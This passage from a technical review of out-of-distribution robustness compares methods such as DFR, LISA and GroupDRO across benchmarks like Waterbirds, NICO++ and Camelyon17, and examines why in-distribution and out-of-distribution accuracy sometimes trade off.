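Small differences on NICO++ also mean little. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each group, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about seven points. With several hundred groups, one may rank worst by chance. ReWeightCRT, the only method below DFR, had slightly higher average accuracy than ERM, so its low score may come from very few images.

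DFR's worse result on NICO++ is harder to explain by chance. Its accuracy on the whole NICO++ test set was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM. Yang and colleagues also tried DFR with eleven different pre-trained models. It beat ERM on Waterbirds with all eleven, but on NICO++ it did worse than ERM with eight, equally well with two and better with one.

DFR probably had too few images for its second stage. NICO++ has 8,726 validation images for 60 classes, or about 145 per class before balancing, compared with about 600 per class in Waterbirds. CRT, which also retrains the last layer but could use the much larger training set, had the highest score on NICO++, which suggests that the retraining itself is not harmful.

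The results without group labels fit this explanation. In that setting, methods balance the classes instead of the groups, which may leave DFR more images to use. DFR then came first on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++, though its three-point lead over ERM on NICO++ is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. So the reversal depends on both the benchmark and how DFR balances its data.

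Even where DFR improves worst-group accuracy, it can make other measures worse. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 27.8 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.9%. Precision for blond hair, the share of people labelled blond who were blond, fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. Yang and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision of this kind. The best method can therefore depend on the measure, even when the test images stay the same.

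### Why a second set of experiments favours LISA

In Bell and colleagues' own results, LISA is the best method on Waterbirds, with 87.0%. Their statement that DFR came first refers to Yang and colleagues' published scores. Yang and colleagues had chosen each method's training settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, to estimate the best result it could achieve. Bell and colleagues reran the methods and chose the settings on validation images, as a user would have to.

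LISA had been second in the published scores but came first in the new ones, so DFR must have scored at least four points below its published 91.0%. The leading methods were also very close, with reweighting at 86.7% and resampling at 85.6%.

Reweighting and resampling balance the groups in nearly the same way, yet they were 9.2 points apart on Waterbirds in the published scores and 1.1 points apart in the new ones. This suggests how much the search for settings can affect a ranking. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then repeated the best one three times. Their error bars, about one point for these two methods, include the variation between repeats but not the variation due to which settings were tried.

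The best method on NICO++ also changed, from CRT to focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. Focal loss had scored slightly below ERM in the published results. The exact ranks are unreliable, but a gain of 22 points on one benchmark and a loss of 14 on another are too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Measuring how much a shortcut matters

Bell and colleagues suspected that benchmarks disagree because they pose different problems. They therefore defined a statistic, K, that measures how much a shortcut adds to the difficulty of a task:

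K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X and Y are the images and correct labels of the worst group in the test set. M_RW is a model trained with reweighting, and M_ERM is the same model trained in the ordinary way. K is positive if M_RW gives the correct labels a higher probability than M_ERM does, zero if the probabilities are equal, and negative if M_RW gives them a lower one.

K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. If these are per-image averages using natural logarithms, as seems likely from their size, the reweighted model gives the correct label about 11 times as much probability as the ordinary model does on CelebA, nearly four times as much on Waterbirds, and only about 0.6 times as much on NICO++.

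Waterbirds scores far above CelebA on mutual information but below it on K. The rankings can differ because mutual information only measures how often the cue and the label occur together, while K also depends on how easily the model can detect the cue and how hard the real task is. If noise covered every background in Waterbirds, the background labels would still correlate with the bird labels, but the model couldn't use the backgrounds to predict the bird.

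To check that K works as intended, Bell and colleagues altered the datasets. K rose when they strengthened the link between background and bird or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, which replaces land and water with town and country scenes, and its K was also 1.32. Computing K with GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

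### Are the benchmarks at fault?

DFR's results could have an explanation that has nothing to do with robustness being specific to a dataset. Perhaps some benchmarks are simply poor measures, and good ones would agree. Bell and colleagues propose three tests of whether a benchmark is a valid measure of methods against shortcuts:

- **ERM failure.** An ordinary model should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for the methods to solve.
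- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that have a similar K, and less with others.

The third test measures how the correlation between methods' scores on two benchmarks changes as the difference in K grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

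ImageNetBG, which tests whether models can recognise objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, fails all three tests. An ordinary model's accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, and the methods' scores vary by 2.2. A method could easily move from first to last by chance. Bell and colleagues also reject MultiNLI, a language benchmark, because its agreement with other benchmarks doesn't depend on K. This reason is less convincing, since they note elsewhere that K values from image and language models are not comparable.

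So poor benchmarks explain some of the disagreement, but not DFR's reversal, because Bell and colleagues do not reject NICO++. The third test also can't show that valid benchmarks would all agree, because it is based on the assumption that the best method depends on the dataset and that benchmarks with different K will disagree.

MMD's scores also count against the objection. Waterbirds and CelebA both pass the tests and have a clear shortcut, yet MMD scored 14.8 points above ERM on Waterbirds and 38.2 points below it on CelebA. The search may have found poor settings for MMD on CelebA, but the reported uncertainty is only about two points, and ERM had the same number of attempts.

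The objection limits what DFR's result on NICO++ shows. NICO++ mostly doesn't test whether a model uses a shortcut, because its K is negative and its test set contains many new combinations. DFR did well on two benchmarks with the problem it was designed for and badly on one with a different problem. These results fit the idea that a method's effect depends on the train–test pair, but they are not evidence that DFR is unreliable against shortcuts.

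### Methods that do well broadly

Bell and colleagues found four methods (CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO) whose scores were typically high and varied little between benchmarks. Resampling came within 2.5 points of the best method on all eight benchmarks for which they list its score, including Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. This is good evidence that one method can do well across many benchmarks, although resampling did so well partly because Bell and colleagues selected it as the best on average over most of the same benchmarks.

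K still explained much of the variation in the scores of many of the steadier methods. But Bell and colleagues compared K with accuracy itself, not with the improvement over ERM. A method may score lower on NICO++ than on Waterbirds because choosing among 60 classes is harder than choosing between two. The link with K is therefore only indirect evidence that a method's benefit depends on the dataset. (They also use K to choose a method for a new dataset, by looking for the benchmark with the closest value.)

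Better pre-training helped on both Waterbirds and NICO++. Yang and colleagues compared versions of one vision model, ViT-B, trained further by ERM on each benchmark. Switching the pre-training data from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 3.6 billion Instagram pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 51.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 50.0% on NICO++. More data alone was not enough to help on both. A CLIP model pre-trained on 2.3 billion captioned images scored higher than the ImageNet version on NICO++, at 33.3%, but lower on Waterbirds, at 39.6%.

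### Earlier comparisons of many methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already questioned the value of special training methods. In their DomainBed experiments, they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms, and carefully implemented ERM matched the best alternatives.

They also compared their ERM results with the best published ones. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. ERM was 5.1 points ahead when they held back paintings for testing, but 1.4 points behind when they held back cartoons. This comparison favours ERM because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work. Their own comparison of the nine algorithms doesn't have this problem.

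Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A user who has no images from the new source cannot tune a method on them, so a score obtained that way may not be achievable in practice. The rule may also affect which method scores best, as in the change from DFR to LISA on Waterbirds.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, viewed special methods more favourably. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. They created three kinds of shift by controlling which combinations of attributes appeared in training: a shortcut, a shortage of examples with some attribute, and a missing attribute value.

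Pre-training and data augmentation often gave large improvements over a standard network. For shortcuts, the best method on average was CycleGAN, which learns to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, while keeping the rest. When some attributes were rare, pre-training on ImageNet was best. Wiles and colleagues found that the best method varied between datasets and between shifts, with no easy way to choose one in advance.

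Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tried to explain such differences by measuring two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that appear in only one of the two datasets, such as the brushstrokes of paintings when all the training images are photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that appear in both but have a different connection with the label. For features z that do not determine the correct label,

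diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Here p describes the training data and q the test data. S contains the features found in only one of them, and T contains those found in both. Suppose half the pictures in each set have water in the background and half have land, but the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures. The diversity shift is then 0 and the correlation shift is 0.45.

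Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each where it trailed ERM by more than that. No algorithm beat ERM on both kinds of shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet had positive totals for diversity shift and negative totals for correlation shift, while VREx and GroupDRO had the opposite pattern.

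The accuracies behind these totals, in per cent, give a less tidy picture. The first four datasets have mainly diversity shift:

| Dataset | ERM | RSC | MMD | SagNet | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| OfficeHome | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 | 43.6 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
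| Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 28.6 | 50.7 | 30.5 | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| CelebA, modified | 87.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

SagNet has a positive total for diversity shift because it beat ERM by 0.1 points on PACS, where ERM's standard error rounds to zero. MMD has a total of +2, but its average accuracy on the four datasets is lower than ERM's. VREx and GroupDRO have positive totals for correlation shift only because of Colored MNIST. This is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label reverses in the test set. Ye and colleagues say it's unclear whether there is a compelling pattern across datasets with the same kind of shift.

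Individual results are stronger evidence than the division into two kinds. VREx gained 26.4 points on Colored MNIST but lost 1.9 on Terra Incognita, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. GroupDRO lost 5.8 points on Terra Incognita, even though it was one of the four methods that Bell and colleagues found to work broadly. Their finding covers benchmarks made to test shortcuts and similar imbalances, so the same methods may not help when the pictures come from somewhere new.

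## Tumour images from a new hospital: when higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy is safe only when OOD accuracy rises with it. Miller and colleagues found no such trend on Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue images whose shifted test set comes from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues examined this dataset more closely and found sets of models whose OOD accuracy fell as their ID accuracy rose, so selecting by ID accuracy would reject models with higher OOD accuracy.

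### Thousands of classifiers from ten networks

The benchmark's creators had trained ten copies of a network, DenseNet-121, from different random seeds. Teney and colleagues froze each copy's internal features and retrained only the last layer, with ten new seeds per copy and for one to ten passes through the data (epochs). This gave them 1,000 classifiers trained by ERM.

For any one network, these classifiers had nearly the same ID accuracy, which makes a trend hard to see. To get more variety, they repeated the retraining with 24 last layers at a time and added a penalty for relying on the same features:

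loss = classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of layers. Here h is the list of features the network computes from the image, and ∇gᵢ(h) is the gradient of layer i's highest class score, which measures how strongly that score responds to each feature. With only two features, a pair of layers that both have gradient (1, 0) adds 1 to the sum, while a pair with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) adds nothing. Training with λ set to 10 produced another 24,000 classifiers.

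In nearly all of the ten networks, among ERM classifiers trained for different numbers of epochs, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The decline was obvious among the more varied classifiers, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell, although this shape wasn't clear for every network.

The evidence from ordinary training is weak, because the ERM classifiers differ so little in ID accuracy that the fall in OOD accuracy is sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. The clearest examples are classifiers trained with a loss that few people would use for a tumour detector. But these classifiers use the same features as the ERM ones, so they show that a classifier could get higher OOD accuracy from those features by giving up some ID accuracy.

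### Why earlier comparisons missed the pattern

Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had compared many models on many datasets and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On Camelyon17, their models had similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies, so they formed a vertical line when plotted. Teney and colleagues got the same vertical line from their own results when they kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together.

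Suppose further training raises one network's ID accuracy from 97.0% to 97.4% but lowers its OOD accuracy from 80% to 76%. It raises a second network's ID accuracy from 97.1% to 97.5% and lowers its OOD accuracy from 65% to 61%. A plot of only the final versions would show two networks with almost the same ID accuracy, one at 76% OOD and the other at 61%. It would not show that both networks lost OOD accuracy during the further training.

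Teney and colleagues also argue that testing many network designs adds less variety than one might expect, because networks with different designs often learn similar things. This agrees with Mania and Sra's finding that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Five other datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets, chosen without knowing what pattern to expect. They trained models with ERM and several common alternatives, such as balancing the classes, but did not use the loss that makes classifiers differ. They ran every experiment with ten seeds and recorded accuracy after every epoch. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, they used worst-group accuracy as the OOD measure.

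| Dataset | Task | ID and OOD results |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Assign a paper to one of 172 categories, with test papers from another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Trade-off after fine-tuning the whole model, almost none after training only the last layer |
| Yearbook | Classify portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly rise together, with a small trade-off among the best models |
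| MIMIC-Readmission | Predict from hospital records whether a patient will soon return | Mostly rise together |

Teney and colleagues count inverse trends on four of the five datasets. Only two of these trends are strong throughout, and one of those is on Waterbirds, which has an artificial shortcut. The research abstracts are probably the best evidence that a trade-off can arise in ordinary data with ordinary training. The trade-off on Yearbook is small, but they point out that it appears at the top of the range, where the leading models fall.

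They also found inverse trends in other researchers' results. Gokhale and colleagues (2022) had compared ways of modifying training data for two language tasks. On three benchmarks for natural language inference, whose test sets differ greatly from the training data, methods with better ID scores had worse OOD scores. In question answering, where the shifts were milder, the two scores rose together.

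### What selection by ID accuracy discards

Training usually produces many candidate models, because researchers try several settings and save a version after each epoch. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, DomainBed, offers three rules for choosing among them. One, training-domain validation, keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out ID examples.

Suppose a network scores 95.0%, 95.6% and 96.0% ID after three successive epochs, and 84%, 81% and 77% OOD. Selecting the version with the best ID accuracy keeps the third, which is seven points worse than the first on the shifted data. Teney and colleagues found this pattern in the research abstracts and Waterbirds, where the epoch with the best ID accuracy was clearly different from the one with the best OOD accuracy. The same problem arose when choosing between methods.

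The rule can also bias a comparison of methods. Suppose a method improves OOD accuracy but lowers ID accuracy. If researchers discard every model whose ID accuracy is below the maximum, they discard the models that would have shown the benefit. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of a study that found modern network designs to be better than special training methods. They also criticise a benchmark paper that reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Every method in that paper was tuned for ID accuracy, so all of them scored 98–99% ID, which left too little variation to show a correlation.

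ID accuracy is still useful. It is often the only measure available, and on MIMIC-Readmission, choosing models by OOD accuracy would have helped only marginally. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also not a fixed limit, since methods that build in additional knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy seen in these experiments.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to check whether selecting models by ID accuracy is safe when the shifted data have no labels. The method measures how often each pair of models gives the same answer on ID data, and how often on OOD data. If these two rates lie on a line across pairs, ID and OOD accuracy should lie on approximately the same line, and its slope and intercept give an estimate of each model's OOD accuracy. The check covers only the models included in it, so if they are all final versions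 tuned for ID accuracy, it probably can't show that an earlier version would have done better on OOD data.

### Two cues and two test sets

A simple example shows how the same two models can follow a positive trend on one test set and an inverse trend on another. Suppose a stable cue gives the right label 80% of the time in every dataset. A shortcut gives the right label 95% of the time in the training data and p% of the time in a test set. A robustness method makes the model use the stable cue instead of the shortcut. Then

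change in test accuracy = 80 − p points

The method lowers accuracy by 10 points if p is 90 and raises it by 50 points if p is 30. Average accuracy over the two test sets rises by 20 points, which hides the loss on the first test set.

The method lowers ID accuracy from 95% to 80% in both cases. On the first test set, the model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, so choosing by ID accuracy works. On the second, the same rule would select a model that is right only 30% of the time. The method works as intended on both, but whether it improves OOD accuracy depends on whether p is above or below 80.

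The average also depends on which test sets a benchmark includes. If p were 90 on nine test sets and 30 on one, the same method would lose four points on average.

### A linear model of the trade-off

In the two-cue example the model uses one cue or the other. Real models can combine cues, and Teney and colleagues analyse a linear model that does so. It predicts a number y from stable features, whose relationship with y never changes, and misleading features, which track y closely in the training data but less closely elsewhere. With one feature of each kind, s and m, their equations become

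y = s + ε

m = y + αη

Here ε and η are independent random noise. The number α sets how noisy the misleading feature is, and only α changes between training and test data. For simplicity, s, ε and η each have mean 0 and variance 1.

A model that uses only the stable feature predicts s. Its error is ε, so its mean squared error is 1 on any data. A model that gives the misleading feature a weight of k predicts (1 − k)s + km. Subtracting this from y leaves an error of (1 − k)ε − kαη, and since the two noises are independent,

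mean squared error = (1 − k)² + k²α²

If α is 0.5 in the training data, the error is smallest at k = 1 / (1 + α²) = 0.8. Ordinary training therefore puts most of the weight on the misleading feature and cuts the ID error from 1 to 0.2. In the test data α changes but k doesn't, because the model has finished training. The table gives the error for several weights and several values of α in the test data:

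| Weight k on the misleading feature | ID error (α = 0.5) | Mild shift (α = 0.6) | Larger shift (α = 1) | Severe shift (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 2.60 |

Under the mild shift, each step that lowers the ID error also lowers the OOD error. Under the larger shift, the OOD error falls at first and then rises. Under the severe shift, it starts rising much earlier, and the model with the lowest ID error has by far the highest OOD error. Even then, a small weight on the misleading feature lowers the OOD error. On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy likewise rose to a peak and then declined.

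Teney and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing models with and without one extra misleading feature. Adding the feature always lowers the ID error, but raises the OOD error if the feature's noise changes enough. In the example, the fully trained model does worse than the one that ignores m when α in the test data is above about 1.22 (α² > 1.5).

They use this result to order the patterns in earlier studies by the size of the shift. With a small shift, such as that between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, ID and OOD accuracy rise together. As the shift grows, more features become misleading. Models with equal ID accuracy may then differ widely in OOD accuracy, because the training data don't determine which features to use. Higher ID accuracy may also go with lower OOD accuracy. With an extreme shift, nearly every feature that is useful ID becomes misleading, and all models do badly.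 They call this ordering "rather informal", and it doesn't account for the kind of shift. In the linear model, a large change in the stable feature s alone would do no harm, because its relationship with y would stay the same.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples can also reverse the trend. They used two collections of images, the first of which was a version of Colored MNIST where a digit's colour is the shortcut. They gave some training digits the wrong label and trained small networks until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with more, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

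The second collection contains satellite images in which the region of the world is a shortcut for the type of object. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on it under three conditions:

| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | Positive |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | Complete | Inverse |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | Incomplete, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

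The wrong labels reversed the trend only when the models memorised them. A shortcut alone was not enough to reverse it here, and Sanyal and colleagues report that wrong labels alone were not enough either.

They explain that a network can't use relevant features to fit a wrong label. To fit an image of a bridge labelled "airport", it has to use irrelevant details of that image. These details vary at random across ordinary ID test images, so relying on them does limited harm. A shift can move many of them in the same direction at once, and then the small errors add up.

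Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Take an example that the classifier correctly places in the positive class, and let n be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. The probability that the shift makes it misclassify the example is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on those features, and γ measures how far the shift pushes against them. σ is the random variation in the shift, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any positive example before the shift. The result applies when C is no larger than nτγ. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 10, the guaranteed minimum probability of an error is 0 with 20 irrelevant features, 71% with 40 and over 99.9% with 100.

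In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised both ID and OOD accuracy when all labels were correct. When some labels were wrong, larger sets still raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise and used more irrelevant features to do so. Even with the same mislabelled training set, the trend depended on the direction of the test set's shift. It was inverse when the shift pushed strongly against the classifier's weights on irrelevant features, and became positive as the shift approached a right angle to those weights.

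These findings can be reconciled with the linear model of Teney and colleagues, where a misleading feature is enough to cause a trade-off and no label is wrong. That model assumes that the stable feature leaves part of y, the term ε, unexplained. If ε were zero, the stable feature would predict y perfectly, and using the misleading one wouldn't reduce the training error. In both accounts, the trained model uses unreliable features to fit what the reliable ones can't explain. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, because a 50% rate of wrong labels is far higher than most users would accept, and stopping training early was enough to restore a positive trend.

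### Benchmarks with a linear trend

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't test for shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show mathematically that the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still had the trend.

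Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to illustrate the problem. In one collection, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tube would miss patients who still need a diagnosis. Testing it on X-rays from a second hospital wouldn't expose this if most patients with collapsed lungs there already had tubes, because the shortcut would still work.

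Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks without a linear trend, and suggest looking for events that disrupt the usual patterns in data, such as a pandemic. A benchmark with a linear trend doesn't meet the conditions, but one without a trend may not meet them either. The trend could be missing because a small test set blurred it by chance, or because the shift was so severe that every model failed.

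Researchers could also overcorrect by favouring benchmarks on which shortcuts fail. A benchmark with a linear trend is a poor test for shortcuts, but it may still represent the data that a model will meet in use. If shortcuts keep working under most real shifts, benchmarks chosen because shortcuts fail on them would overstate the value of removing shortcuts. Nobody has a good estimate of how often real shifts make shortcuts fail, and Teney and colleagues say that making one is difficult.

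### Inverse trends inside a positive average

Some existing test sets may already contain the harmful shift, mixed with easier examples. OODSelect, a search method by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, looks for subsets that contain it. It gives every shifted test example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, with a penalty for departing from a chosen subset size. The researchers used one group of models to choose the examples and a separate group to measure the correlation.

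The table lists the largest subsets found with a correlation below −0.3. The correlation on the full chest X-ray set was 0.86.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest subset with an inverse trend | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
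| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, another wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The two Camelyon17 rows use the same models and the same training images, but a much larger share of one hospital's images breaks the trend that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. According to MIT EECS, some of the best models at the first hospital in the X-ray data were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

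Searching for subsets that break a trend will tend to turn some up, so the results need to be compared with subsets chosen in other ways. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the inverse trends. The inverse trends also held when the researchers selected examples with one family of network designs and measured the correlation with another, though their strength changed.

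It is much less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-rays, conditions affecting the lining of the lungs were only modestly more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The tissue images come with too little information for a similar check. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the selected photographs, but the descriptions were inconsistent. A hospital therefore can't yet use the subsets to tell which of its patients a model will fail.

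Whether a subset shows an inverse trend also depends on the models' training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which, like CLIP, learn from images and text. They did not train these models on the benchmarks. On the subsets they examined, the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy was positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against treating this as robustness, because it is unclear which data count as ID for such models.

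In one version of the paper, the researchers write that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of averaging, and in the conference version that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the results better, since the effect holds for most of the X-rays but only a small part of the PACS sketches.

### What no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems may seem to settle whether one method could work on every test set. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe two of them in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The first says that every learning algorithm has an accuracy of 50% on unseen examples when averaged over all possible two-class problems, with each problem counted equally. The second says that every algorithm has some task on which it is likely to do badly although another algorithm does perfectly.

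The first result is easy to check in a small case. Suppose two examples remain unseen and each could be "tumour" or "normal", so there are four ways to label them. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings and neither right under the last, so its average over the four labellings is one right out of two.

The calculation counts all four labellings as equally likely, whatever the training data. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this amounts to assuming that training data provide no evidence about the labels of unseen examples. If that were true of tissue images, no detector could work even on new images from its own hospital. But many models reach 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17.

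Goldblum and colleagues explain the difference through compression. Data with regular patterns can be described briefly, which is almost never possible for random data. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by ten digits or more. Real datasets can be shortened a great deal, and neural networks favour simple patterns. In one experiment, the researchers arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images. Networks designed for photographs learned from them even though the data had no spatial structure.

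The theorems also compare algorithms across learning problems, whereas robustness concerns how a model that has already learned one problem performs when the test data change. A similar argument would show that no method beats another on average over every conceivable shift, including shifts that make tumours look like healthy tissue and healthy tissue look like tumours. But hospitals differ in limited ways. A method could do well on all the differences that occur without doing well on every conceivable one, and the theorems don't establish whether such a method exists.

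*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) argues that many standard algorithms need an assumption about the problem as well as data, and that one can justify an algorithm relative to that assumption. A robustness method might assume that image colours vary between hospitals but the shapes of tumour cells don't. The method is a reasonable choice wherever that assumption holds, and we need experiments to find out where it does.

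Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic about general methods. They argue that a user can automate much of the choice between algorithms by testing each one on held-out data, with little drawback. That works when the held-out data resemble the data the model will be used on. If the held-out data come from the training hospital and the model is meant for another hospital, the user is selecting by ID accuracy, and on Camelyon17 that can mean choosing the wrong model.

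## The same kind of shift at different strengths

In the linear model of Teney and colleagues, relying partly on the misleading feature helped under a mild shift but hurt under a severe shift of the same kind. Similarly, a trained network can be more accurate than others at one level of noise or artistic style and less accurate than them at a stronger level. Some of these reversals are no larger than the measurement error, and at the strongest levels many models do no better than chance.

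### Handwritten digits with ten levels of noise

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced strengths. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained small networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ERM and more than 20 other methods, with 20 combinations of settings and starting weights for each method.

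The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the three models from each method that did best at level 4. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images. CAD discourages internal features that reveal which training source an image came from.

| Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1 ± 1.0 | 78.7 ± 3.1 | 58.6 ± 4.0 |
| Mixup | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 2.3 | 69.2 ± 1.9 |
| VREx | 90.1 ± 1.7 | 74.3 ± 5.6 | 53.4 ± 6.4 |
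| ERM | 77.8 ± 2.8 | 47.7 ± 5.2 | 26.5 ± 5.0 |

CAD is 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at noise level 4 and 10.6 points behind at level 6. If the two scores have independent errors a and b, the error of their difference is √(a² + b²), which is 1.1 points at level 4 and 4.4 points at level 6. CAD's lead at level 4 is smaller than this error, so the two methods may perform equally well there. Mixup's lead at level 6 is 2.4 times the error, so the methods clearly separate as the noise grows.

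The full results contain a better example of a swap. Among models chosen for their accuracy at level 2, SagNet, which trains a network to ignore an image's style, scored 99.14 ± 0.11% at that level and Mixup scored 98.69 ± 0.15%. At level 6, the same SagNet models scored 17.6 ± 4.1% and the same Mixup models scored 53.6 ± 2.9%. SagNet's lead of about half a point at level 2 is 2.4 times its error, but with so many methods to compare, a few such leads will arise by chance. Mixup's 36-point lead at level 6 is seven times its error.

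At level 10 most methods score close to 10%, which is what guessing gives with ten digits, so crossings there mean very little. For example, a method called IGA failed to train properly and got only 17.9% of clean digits right, compared with 99.4% for ERM. At level 10, IGA scored 12.7 ± 3.8% and ERM 10.1 ± 1.1%. IGA scored higher only because ERM's accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

To find out why methods respond differently, Li and colleagues mapped which parts of a digit influenced the best ERM and CAD models. The ERM model relied more on small local details, and the CAD model relied more on the overall shape. Both cues work on clean digits, but noise destroys the local details first. They expect that the point where a cue stops working depends on the task and the shift, so testing at only one level can't locate it.

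The ranking also depends on the network. Mixup was 15 points ahead of ERM on the small network, but with the larger ResNet-50 it was 12 points behind at level 4, at 85.4 ± 3.7% against ERM's 97.4 ± 0.3%.

### Training on a strong shift

Li and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to cope with heavy noise also copes with light noise. They trained ERM models on clean images together with images at one level of shift, and compared them with models trained on clean images alone.

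As expected, training on digits with strong Gaussian noise also helped at milder noise levels. For rotated digits, training on the largest rotation, 80 degrees, could lower accuracy at the smallest angles. The third test used CIFAR-10 photographs made darker and grainier, as if taken in poor light. Training at level 5 of 10 helped at milder levels, but training at level 10 lowered accuracy under mild shifts and even on clean photographs.

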